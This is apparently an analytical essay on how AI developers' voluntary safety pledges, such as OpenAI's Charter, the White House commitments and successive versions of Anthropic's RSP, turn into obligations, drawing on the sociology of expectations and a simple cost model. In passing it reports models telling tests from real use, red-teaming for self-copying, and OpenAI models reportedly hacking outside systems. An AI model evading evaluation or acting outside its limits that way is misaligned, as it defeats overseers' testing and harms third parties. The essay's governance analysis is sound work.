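# How public safety promises by AI developers shape later obligations and research agendas

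## What AI developers have promised about safety since 2018

A safety promise is a public statement by an AI developer about what it will or will not do to keep its systems safe. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made an early and unusually far-reaching one in 2018. Most of the large developers have since made promises too, alone or in groups that a government brought together. Nearly all of these promises were voluntary at first. Lawmakers later turned parts of some into law, plaintiffs have quoted others in court, and companies have rewritten or dropped a few.

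### The terms

The promises mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can handle a wide variety of tasks. A promise about frontier models covers a changing set of products as more capable models are developed.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. It differs from preventing misuse, since an obedient model could still help a criminal. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. When the testers act as attackers, the industry calls it red-teaming. A safeguard lowers the risk from a dangerous capability. Examples include training the model to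 refuse, filtering its answers, and securing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), which a thief could run on other machines.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and manage catastrophic risk from its models. It usually names the dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards to apply if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They also report that testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This is a problem for any promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place", because it depends on a reliable test for X.

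### The main dates

- 2018: OpenAI published its Charter, with a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to human-level AI first.
- July 2023: Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, mainly on testing, security and public reporting.
- July 2023: OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to alignment and gave itself four years to solve the core problem.
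- September 2023: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), promising to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2025: California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Company safety frameworks served as a foundation for it, according to GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance.
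- February 2026: Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the RSP, a substantial rewrite.
- September 2026: Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
- November 2026: Four nonprofits sued five developers in San Francisco, and within days California sued OpenAI, as the state Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

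### Five kinds of promise

Most of these documents mix several kinds of promise, and it helps to pull them apart, because they fail in different ways.

Promises of procedure are the most common. A company says that it will run tests, publish results or appoint a responsible officer. The White House commitments of July 2023 are mostly of this kind. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them, and the full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

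1. have insiders and outsiders red-team their models;
2. share information about dangers with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy;
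8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as publishing a report with a new model. The promise to "give priority to research" is almost impossible to check, and the eighth item is hardly a safety promise. Under the more detailed red-teaming item, testers were to look at biological, chemical and cyber risks, models that control physical equipment, and whether a model could copy itself.

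The promises about particular models in the July 2023 White House commitments cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major model released since then is covered. If the frontier moves with the market, a company whose new model only matches its best rival's does not have to report on it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the text set no date for this. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

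Shortly afterwards, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a dangerous ability, report it, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. Ee and O'Brien also thought it an open question whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

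A promise of restraint commits a developer not to train or deploy a model unless certain conditions are met. The best-known example is Anthropic's RSP. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarized it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's interest in such policies, singled out the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part. Restraint demands far more of a developer than procedure does, at least on paper, because keeping the promise could mean shelving a finished product.

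The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread this kind of promise across much of the industry. Besides large American companies, the signatories included Zhipu in China, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments. Under the text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep it below the thresholds.

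This is an advance on 2023 because a test result now affects a decision. But each company sets its own thresholds. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the text leaves that assessment to the company. Neither condition stops a company from setting a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. The text also lets companies change their approach later if they publish their reasons, and withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

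Promises of resources look more concrete. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and dedicated "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over four years. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the same pledge would come to 2% of the total. Outsiders also cannot see how a developer divides up its chips. In this case insiders raised the alarm, when half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised amount.

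In the same announcement, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, by July 2027. This promise is loose in one respect, because a team acting in good faith can still miss a scientific target, and OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed. OpenAI did set a standard in a footnote, which required a solution to come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. The date also matters outside the company, because researchers choosing a field and officials deciding whether to act learn from it that the people closest to the problem think four years might be enough.

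The last kind of promise depends on what rivals do, and the most striking example is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

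It seems that only OpenAI could have triggered this clause, because the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned or has better-than-even odds of success. OpenAI never had to act on the clause, but used it as evidence of its good character. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Under the new principles, OpenAI is expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

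Anthropic's RSP also depends on what rivals do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that the policy had always included a warning that the company might remove key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This kind of escape clause lets a company give up less if its rivals prove careless, whereas under the Charter OpenAI was to give up more if a rival proved careful.

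### Who is listening, and what they can do

Of all the audiences for a company's safety promises, its employees know the most about whether it keeps them. Companies use these promises to recruit. The Superalignment announcement, for example, advertised jobs and urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Employees who think the company has broken its word can object internally, resign, or talk to reporters, though this may have no effect for a long time. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

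Investors can withhold money, sell their shares, or sue if a misleading statement makes them lose money, so companies talk to them differently than to the public. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they didn't know about the risks.

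Customers can leave a developer when they object to its conduct. Desmarais reports that some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in early 2026 after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War. However, they objected to military work, not to a broken safety promise. By September OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so the boycott cannot have hurt it much.

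Rivals have no contract to enforce, but they can copy a promise or treat another company's breach as a reason to loosen their own promises. Developers do copy one another. Anthropic hoped that every frontier developer would adopt a policy like the RSP. Five days after the White House event, four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

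Governments have the strongest tools, since they can legislate, issue subpoenas and go to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after that filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether the motion caused the pause, but OpenAI made this promise of restraint while it was being sued. A government can also treat a promise as a reason not to intervene. Basu interprets the September 2026 Accord this way, as making self-regulation the US government's official response to a series of safety failures.

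The public is in the weakest position. Most people who would suffer from a failure never signed anything with an AI company and may not use its products, so they depend on someone else to act for them. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits try to do this, using the developers' own statements about catastrophic risk as evidence. California's case rests more directly on safety promises. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The state argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's unsafe experiments.

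If those allegations are true, OpenAI's assurances did little to restrain the company and left outsiders to bear the costs. Yet the state's case would be weaker without those assurances. The wording of a safety promise alone rarely determines whether it constrains the company that made it or merely reassures others while leaving them with the work and the costs.

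## How expectations about technology turn into requirements

The obligations a promise creates for its maker depend a great deal on how other people respond to it. Sociologists have studied this since the early 1990s, mostly in fields far from AI, such as industrial filters, gene therapy and nanotechnology. Their specialism, the sociology of expectations, is part of science and technology studies (STS), which treats research and engineering as social activities. The specialism's central claim is that statements about the future change what people do in the present. A convincing forecast can attract money, researchers and press attention to a technology that doesn't exist yet, which makes the technology more likely to exist.

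Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as looking at the future instead of into it. They study how people now use the prospect of routine animal-to-human organ transplants to raise money, coordinate work or manage their own uncertainty, rather than trying to forecast whether such transplants will become routine. In their view, expectations matter most where there is no product to sell yet and researchers have to keep investors interested for years.

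The need for funding can shape such statements as much as the science does. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) recounts Ulrike Felt's comparison of press coverage in four countries in the late 1980s, after physicists found materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In Switzerland, where researchers at an IBM laboratory had made an important discovery, newspapers mostly kept to technical details. The American press ran stories about dream technologies and a race with Japan. The physics was the same in both countries, but American universities knew they needed public support to get public money.

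### The promise-requirement cycle

Harro van Lente, who had trained as a physicist, worked out how such statements come to bind people. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels, and followed this in three cases: a research project at the company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Sociologists now call the mechanism the promise-requirement cycle. One turn of it goes roughly like this:

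1. Someone voices a broad promise, for instance that a new material will change an industry.
2. Others have to take a position on it. Ignoring it is also a position, and an awkward one if competitors go ahead.
3. An agenda forms, as the people who take the promise seriously settle on what they need to find out.
4. A funder or manager opens a protected space, meaning a budget or a project in which researchers can work for a while without showing a profit.
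5. The researchers restate the promise as specifications, a list of things the technology must be able to do.
6. Funders and colleagues judge the results against those specifications.
7. The researchers make a new promise on the strength of the results, and ask for another round.

By the last of these steps, a possibility that someone raised to attract interest has become a standard that people can fail to meet, even if nobody planned it. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad 2004), a background paper for a research workshop, adds that repeated rounds may narrow the gap between the promise and the actual work, but don't always. According to Audétat, the results can fall far short of the original promise as long as they convince someone to pay for the next round.

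Membrane technology, the sophisticated filtration of liquids and gases, is the best-known example. Van Lente attended the engineers' conferences and exhibitions and interviewed them. In 1998 he published an article on the case with Arie Rip, who had supervised the thesis. The engineers he met were at least as interested in one another as in finding and solving problems, which is how most people, including many engineers, see their work. They asked what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got, and they worried about missing out.

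At first, "membrane technology" was little more than a name for a field that might become important. Once a few firms and governments took it seriously, the others had to decide whether to do the same, and fear of falling behind pushed them towards joining. Money became available, colleagues became interested, and the name came to describe actual research. Each organisation then took the others' efforts as proof that the field was real and deserved more effort. One interviewee even counted van Lente's own research as evidence, reasoning that if a university was already writing the history of membrane technology, the field must be worth taking into account.

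This is good evidence that a promise can put pressure on people who never made it. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because someone who studies a field that succeeded will see promises become requirements but miss the ones everybody ignored.

The case also shows why promoters of a new technology rarely have to argue from scratch. Van Lente found that small promises rest on larger ones. The promise of a particular new material depends on the promise of membrane technology, which depends on a general belief that technology will keep improving. Most people leave it to engineers to decide where the next improvement will come from. This gives engineers a lot of freedom, but they also take the blame if their country falls behind in a technology that everyone else considers promising.

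### What happens when promises fail

Audétat points out that many cases don't fit the cycle. Some technologies produce results but lose their backers because they bother vested interests or aren't attractive enough to venture capitalists. Others never produce the promised breakthrough but keep their funding, as if the obligation to deliver "could perpetually be postponed". Hardly anyone is held accountable for a failed promise. Audétat's exceptions are cases where someone misled patients or committed provable fraud, as at Theranos, the blood-testing company whose managers were criminally convicted.

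Popular ideas about hype may discourage people from examining why promises fail. The consultancy Gartner popularised a curve in which excitement about a new technology peaks early, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then slowly recovers. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, objects that the curve makes disappointment look like a law of nature. If every technology goes through a trough, the people who inflated the expectations don't have to explain the failure, and little is learned from it.

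Memories of past expectations can also complicate debates about the future. Brown and Michael distinguish between recalling how people once saw the future, which they call "retrospecting prospects", and using those recollections to argue about the future now, which they call "prospecting retrospects". They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Its promise was a convenient supply of donor organs, but people feared that a patient's body might reject an organ because the species are too different, or that an animal disease might infect the patient because they are too similar. Brown and Michael studied two decades of documents, interviewed researchers, officials and surgeons, and ran focus groups with the public. The people they spoke to routinely compared the field with others, such as gene therapy, so a failure in one field can affect how much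 people believe in the next. Joly reports that after gene therapy disappointed, even the US Food and Drug Administration reassessed the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

Brown and Michael also describe a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit how things turned out. In the promise-requirement cycle, this means that the standard for judging a project can change after the promise is made. If the people who judge the project no longer remember exactly what its makers promised, a modest result can look like a success.

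*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006), an editorial that synthesized earlier work, helped to establish two of the field's basic concepts. Expectations are performative, which means that stating them helps to bring about what they describe. They are also situated, which means that what people expect depends on their position, such as how close they are to the research. Borup and Konrad wrote in an earlier paper that a vision of the future often includes a script, with roles for developers, users and others.

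### The public as an audience

The public usually has a small role in the script. Joly calls this a regime of techno-scientific promises, a stable set of rules and habits by which promises attract resources. In such a regime, a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. It gains legitimacy by addressing an urgent problem, often presented as a race or a moral duty. In 2004, for example, a senior US commerce official argued that it would be unethical to halt nanotechnology because the technology might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see. Credibility depends on the promoter's record and allies, and above all on support from specialists. Promoters can also gain credibility by presenting progress as a law. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years, makes future advances seem bound to arrive on schedule.

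As money, skills and related products accumulate around one option, alternatives without early support die out, and the favored option comes to look like a necessity. Joly's example is agricultural research, where genetically modified crops crowded out ecological methods that might have brought wide benefits. Joly admits that nobody can prove the neglected path would have been better. Promoters of the favored option no longer have to show that it would have been worse, which nobody can prove either.

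Joly sums up the promoters' message as a request to let them work "without too much interference from civil society", so that people can enjoy the results later as customers and citizens. This treats people outside the field as passive recipients, and promoters call those who resist enemies of innovation. This happened in France to opponents of genetically modified maize that would produce an enzyme for patients with cystic fibrosis. Their critics accused them of keeping a treatment from sick children. It later turned out that there were alternatives to the modified plants and reason to take the risk of pollen contamination seriously.

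Governments can make this worse when they promote a technology they are also supposed to regulate. Promoters also tend to describe a technology differently to different audiences, which gives anyone who hears both descriptions a reason to distrust them. They tell investors and patent offices that it is radically new, but tell worried citizens that it is a cleaner and more precise version of what people have always done.

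Joly's alternative is "collective experimentation", in which people with a stake in a problem help choose the goals and try things out. Examples include patients' associations that take part in medical research, farmers who breed plants with scientists, and open-source software. Joly acknowledges that the work is slow and loosely coordinated, and that many people would rather wait for others to take the risks.

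### Why gloomy stories about AI spread

The promises in these studies are mostly positive, and Borup and Konrad noted that expectations in most fields tend to be more positive than negative. AI was an exception in the 2010s, at least in the press. In September 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. They had applied an algorithm to 702 occupations, assuming that AI would acquire the skills people then expected of it. By early 2014 the estimate had become a headline that 47% of all jobs would be automated by 2034. A forecast that new jobs would balance the losses, which the Pew Research Center reported in 2014, received very little attention.

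Audétat explains this by the scarcity of attention. People can read and watch only so much, and the amount on offer has grown rapidly, so scientists and companies have to compete for notice. For years they did so with hopeful promises, such as an end to cancer or ageing. Eventually these became too optimistic to believe, and grim forecasts were both more gripping and more credible. Like the hopeful promises, grim forecasts could also win support for a technology. Talk of mass unemployment helped to attract investment in AI and put pressure on governments to draw up national strategies. Audétat names big technology companies as the main source of such talk.

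I would be wrong to treat this as settled.

Audétat did not measure how the forecasts spread, and a striking number may have helped them spread as much as the pessimism did. Audétat also treated the idea of general AI as having little to do with computer science, a view that is much harder to defend in 2026. But Audétat is still right that a forecast can spread for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

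Joly describes a technological promise as beginning with the claim "You have a problem and I have the solution". This applies to safety promises because a developer usually makes one together with a warning. A developer that warns of catastrophe and presents itself as the careful one is making a version of this claim, even if it is sincere.

### Expectations and undertakings

Sociologists of expectations use the word "promise" differently from most people. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) gives an example from a Twitter conversation about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Jack Stilgoe, using the word as it is used in science and technology studies (STS), mentioned David Keith's "promise" that geoengineering would be "cheap and technically easy". Keith wasn't sure what promise Stilgoe meant. Oliver Morton objected that the word suggests a moral lapse if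 things turn out otherwise.

In everyday language, Nerlich explains, a promise creates an obligation. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. Someone who says "I promise to feed the cat" takes on a duty by saying it. In science and technology studies (STS), "promise" is closer to "potential", as in "a promising technology", and may not have been made by anyone.

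An expectation is a shared belief about what will happen. If it fails, people are disappointed and may put their money elsewhere. An undertaking is something one party owes another, so if it is broken, people who relied on it have a complaint against whoever gave it.

Expectations can still create obligations. Brown and Michael describe van Lente's concept of technological promise as "a tacit contractual language", and Nerlich quotes van Lente and colleagues on expectations "building mutually binding obligations and agendas". These obligations develop gradually. Nobody had promised to build better membranes, and the pressure to do so grew as firms and funders committed themselves. An AI developer that makes a safety pledge states the obligation at the start, but the money, tests and outside pressure that would give it force may never follow.

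Many AI safety promises combine an undertaking with an expectation. In OpenAI's Superalignment announcement, the share of computing power was an undertaking, while the four-year goal was closer to an expectation. Anthropic's original undertaking to pause rested on the expectations that tests would reveal dangerous abilities and that safeguards could be ready in time. If expectations like these fail, a company has a reason, possibly a good one, to rewrite the undertaking.

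Safety promises also differ in what they offer. Membrane researchers offered a benefit and wanted funding, whereas a developer that promises restraint mostly wants trust or permission to carry on. The protected space in this case is time for the developer to build under its own rules. The White House commitments of 2023 provided something like this, since the companies meant them to last until regulation arrived. The result is also harder to judge. Researchers can test whether a membrane filters, but when no disaster happens, the public can't tell whether a developer's restraint prevented one.

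The biggest difference, I think, lies in the effect of rivals.

In membrane technology, every advance by a competitor was a reason to do more of what the field had promised, but it gives an AI developer that has promised to hold back a reason to hold back less. Escape clauses make that reason explicit. Rivals still copy the less demanding parts of a safety promise, such as publishing a safety framework, which the Seoul signatories agreed to do and which demands far less of a developer than shelving a model. The general belief in progress also works against restraint, because people are much more used to blaming engineers for falling behind than for going too fast.

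### What the theory predicts for safety promises

None of these studies examines AI developers' safety promises, and all except Audétat's work on AI hype are about other technologies. Any prediction about those promises is therefore an extrapolation, but the cycle suggests several that could be tested.

If van Lente's theory applies to broad safety promises, they should become more specific as other people respond to them, and the specific version should become the standard for judging the company. Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, closely resemble van Lente's specifications, and a framework that legislators write into law has become a legal requirement. The theory would be weaker if many governments, researchers and rivals took up a promise and it didn't become more specific.

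A promise should also constrain a developer more when its audience controls something the developer still needs. Researchers in van Lente's cycle have to return to their funders, who can refuse them another round. An AI developer with plenty of capital and no need for a licence may never have to seek such approval. If such a company kept an expensive promise that nobody could have punished it for breaking, then conscience or internal rules, which the theory leaves out, would have influenced its decision.

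A developer that misses a target will probably make a new promise and revise its account of the old one, with little or no penalty. In 2026, for example, Holden Karnofsky defended a new version of Anthropic's policy by saying that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped. His account may still be accurate. Written policies have an advantage over the hopes that surrounded xenotransplantation, because anyone can compare a later account with the earlier text. If a court held a developer to its original wording, at real cost to the company, that would be evidence against the prediction that missed targets bring little or no penalty.

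Joly's account implies that the public will remain an audience, receiving assurances about tests that the companies design and run. It also implies that a promised fix can become a reason to delay action. In one respect the public is worse off than in Joly's cases, where people at least stood to get a useful product from the promise. With a safety promise, they bear the risk if it fails. The prediction would be wrong if people outside the companies gained a real say over which risks are acceptable, rather than just a chance to comment on thresholds a company had already chosen.

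These conditions matter because the theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact. A pledge that becomes law counts as a completed cycle, one that a company drops counts as a collapse of expectations, which is common, and one that remains unfulfilled for years counts as another delay in the obligation to deliver. A fairer test would compare equally specific promises made to different audiences. If developers keep pledges to publish test results just as reliably when nobody can withhold anything from them as when a regulator or major customer can, the audience matters much less than the theory implies.

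## What makes a voluntary pledge hold, and what loosens it

A voluntary safety pledge eventually becomes inconvenient, such as when a model is ready before its safeguards are or a rival releases something better. The company's response then depends partly on values that outsiders can't observe and partly on what it stands to lose, which they can at least estimate.

### A simple model

The model below covers only the losses. It is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a company puts a dollar value on everything and keeps a pledge when

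C < p(R + F) + V

C is the cost of keeping the pledge, such as the sales a company loses by delaying the release of a finished model. If the company breaks the pledge, the chance that someone notices is p, the loss of trust among customers, recruits and officials is R, and the legal penalty is F. V is what the company gains from the safeguard itself. Better security, for example, also protects trade secrets.

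Let C be $200 million, R $300 million, F $1 million and V zero. If outsiders have an even chance of noticing a breach, the company expects to lose half of $301 million, or about $150 million, by breaking its pledge. Keeping the pledge costs $200 million, so the company breaks it. If the chance of detection is 0.9, the expected loss is about $271 million and the company keeps the pledge. The threshold is a detection chance of about 0.66. A legal penalty of $1 million hardly affects the result. With an even chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million for the company to keep the pledge.

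Now suppose the $200 million assumed that rivals would stop too. If one of them refuses and takes another $150 million of business during the pause, C rises to $350 million. That is more than R and F together, so the company breaks the pledge even if everyone is certain to notice, and better monitoring won't help. Keeping the pledge would require stopping the rival, raising the penalty a great deal, or finding a safeguard that pays for itself. The rival's refusal probably lowers R as well, because people are slower to blame a company for doing what its competitors do.

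The inequality leaves out the option of revising the pledge before it comes due. Suppose an open revision would cost the company $100 million in lost trust, which is less than R because the company hid nothing. With a 0.9 probability of detection, the company would rather keep the pledge than break it, but it would prefer revising it to either.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their own options, provided the other side can see that they have. A general who burns the bridge behind the army can no longer retreat, so a threat to stand and fight becomes believable. Schelling's commercial example is the "right" to be sued, which helps a company because others would have little reason to rely on its promises if it couldn't be sued.

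A developer could bind itself in a similar way by signing a contract with a penalty for breach, or by giving an outside body a veto over releases. Anthropic kept the power to amend its own policy. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that Anthropic set up alongside the board.

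### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

Anthropic's RSP is the best case for testing these ideas because the company has published every version and its employees have argued about the changes in public. In the launch announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an employee was pleased that Anthropic had "formally committed" to the policy.

The original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. This requirement implied a pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Anthropic wrote in bold type on the second page that following the scheme committed it to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, in that case.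 In the announcement, it said the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

Anthropic later said it had hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition for launching its own models, and that rivals would copy it. It also hoped that the industry and governments would use each threshold to agree that a danger had arrived, and that governments would be helping with the most demanding safeguards by the time they became necessary.

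The pressure inside the company seems to have worked, at least for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic developed filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this took more than research. Engineers had to build the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky isn't sure that the goal deserved so much effort, but he thinks the company would not have reached it without something like the RSP. The filters exist, but the claim that they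 depended on such a policy is the judgment of an insider who worked on the RSP.

Other developers also imitated Anthropic's framework, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar ones within months. The hopes for agreement and government help mostly went unmet. Anthropic found that its models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it, and the US government became more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

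Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He says a long voluntary pause was never among the main goals. The policies were supposed to work through embarrassment, since a company that had publicly tied a safeguard to safe development would try hard not to be caught without it. In the model's terms, Karnofsky was relying on R and expected companies to build the safeguards early enough that C never became very large.

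### Escape clauses

METR's original advice already allowed for careless rivals. A developer could write into its policy that it might continue scaling if other companies' progress was creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. This would have discouraged developers from using the clause, since few companies want to announce that their product is dangerous.

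The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much narrower exception, which would not have applied to ordinary competition. GovAI quotes it as covering an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help in the defence.

The second version, of October 2024, greatly widened the exception by no longer requiring the rival to be a bad actor. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

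OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

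OpenAI's trigger is somewhat stricter than the one in Anthropic's second version, because the rival must have released something. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards ahead of the rival's, though that is a low bar if the rival has none to speak of. The weak point is the finding about overall risk. METR's wording required a company to admit danger before using the clause, whereas OpenAI must find that its adjustment adds little danger. OpenAI makes that finding itself, when it has a commercial reason to conclude that the added danger is small. GovAI saw the same problem in Anthropic's old clause, which gave the company a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models.

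A pledge with an escape clause still has value. A company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure might keep a conditional one, and readers who know the conditions can plan accordingly. But the clause lowers R exactly when a rival has already raised C, because the company can say it warned everyone.

Anthropic also loosened its policy in ways that had nothing to do with rivals. According to the changelog in version 3.4, the October 2024 revision replaced tests named in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the thresholds. It also dropped the requirement to leave a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the point of danger, because the science of testing couldn't yet support such a precise figure. In March 2025, less than two months before activating ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level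 by the time it had built models at the level below. That promise was meant to ensure that there would be a next stopping point. The month it activated ASL-3, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For instance, it said that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the weights. Still, a company that can adjust a standard shortly before having to meet it is under less pressure than the original text suggested.

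### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The main changes were these:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop training or deployment if the required safeguards aren't ready | No general promise to pause; delays in two situations that depend on rivals |
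| Security against states (RAND Security Level 4) | Expected of Anthropic at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research threshold | A model that can do the job of an entry-level researcher, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | A doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
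| Future safeguards | Higher ASLs, largely undefined | A Roadmap of dated goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic will try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had but gave up promises about more dangerous models. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security by the attackers it could stop, and Level 4 would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level adversaries. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't match it. Now it starts from a lower standard and will go higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

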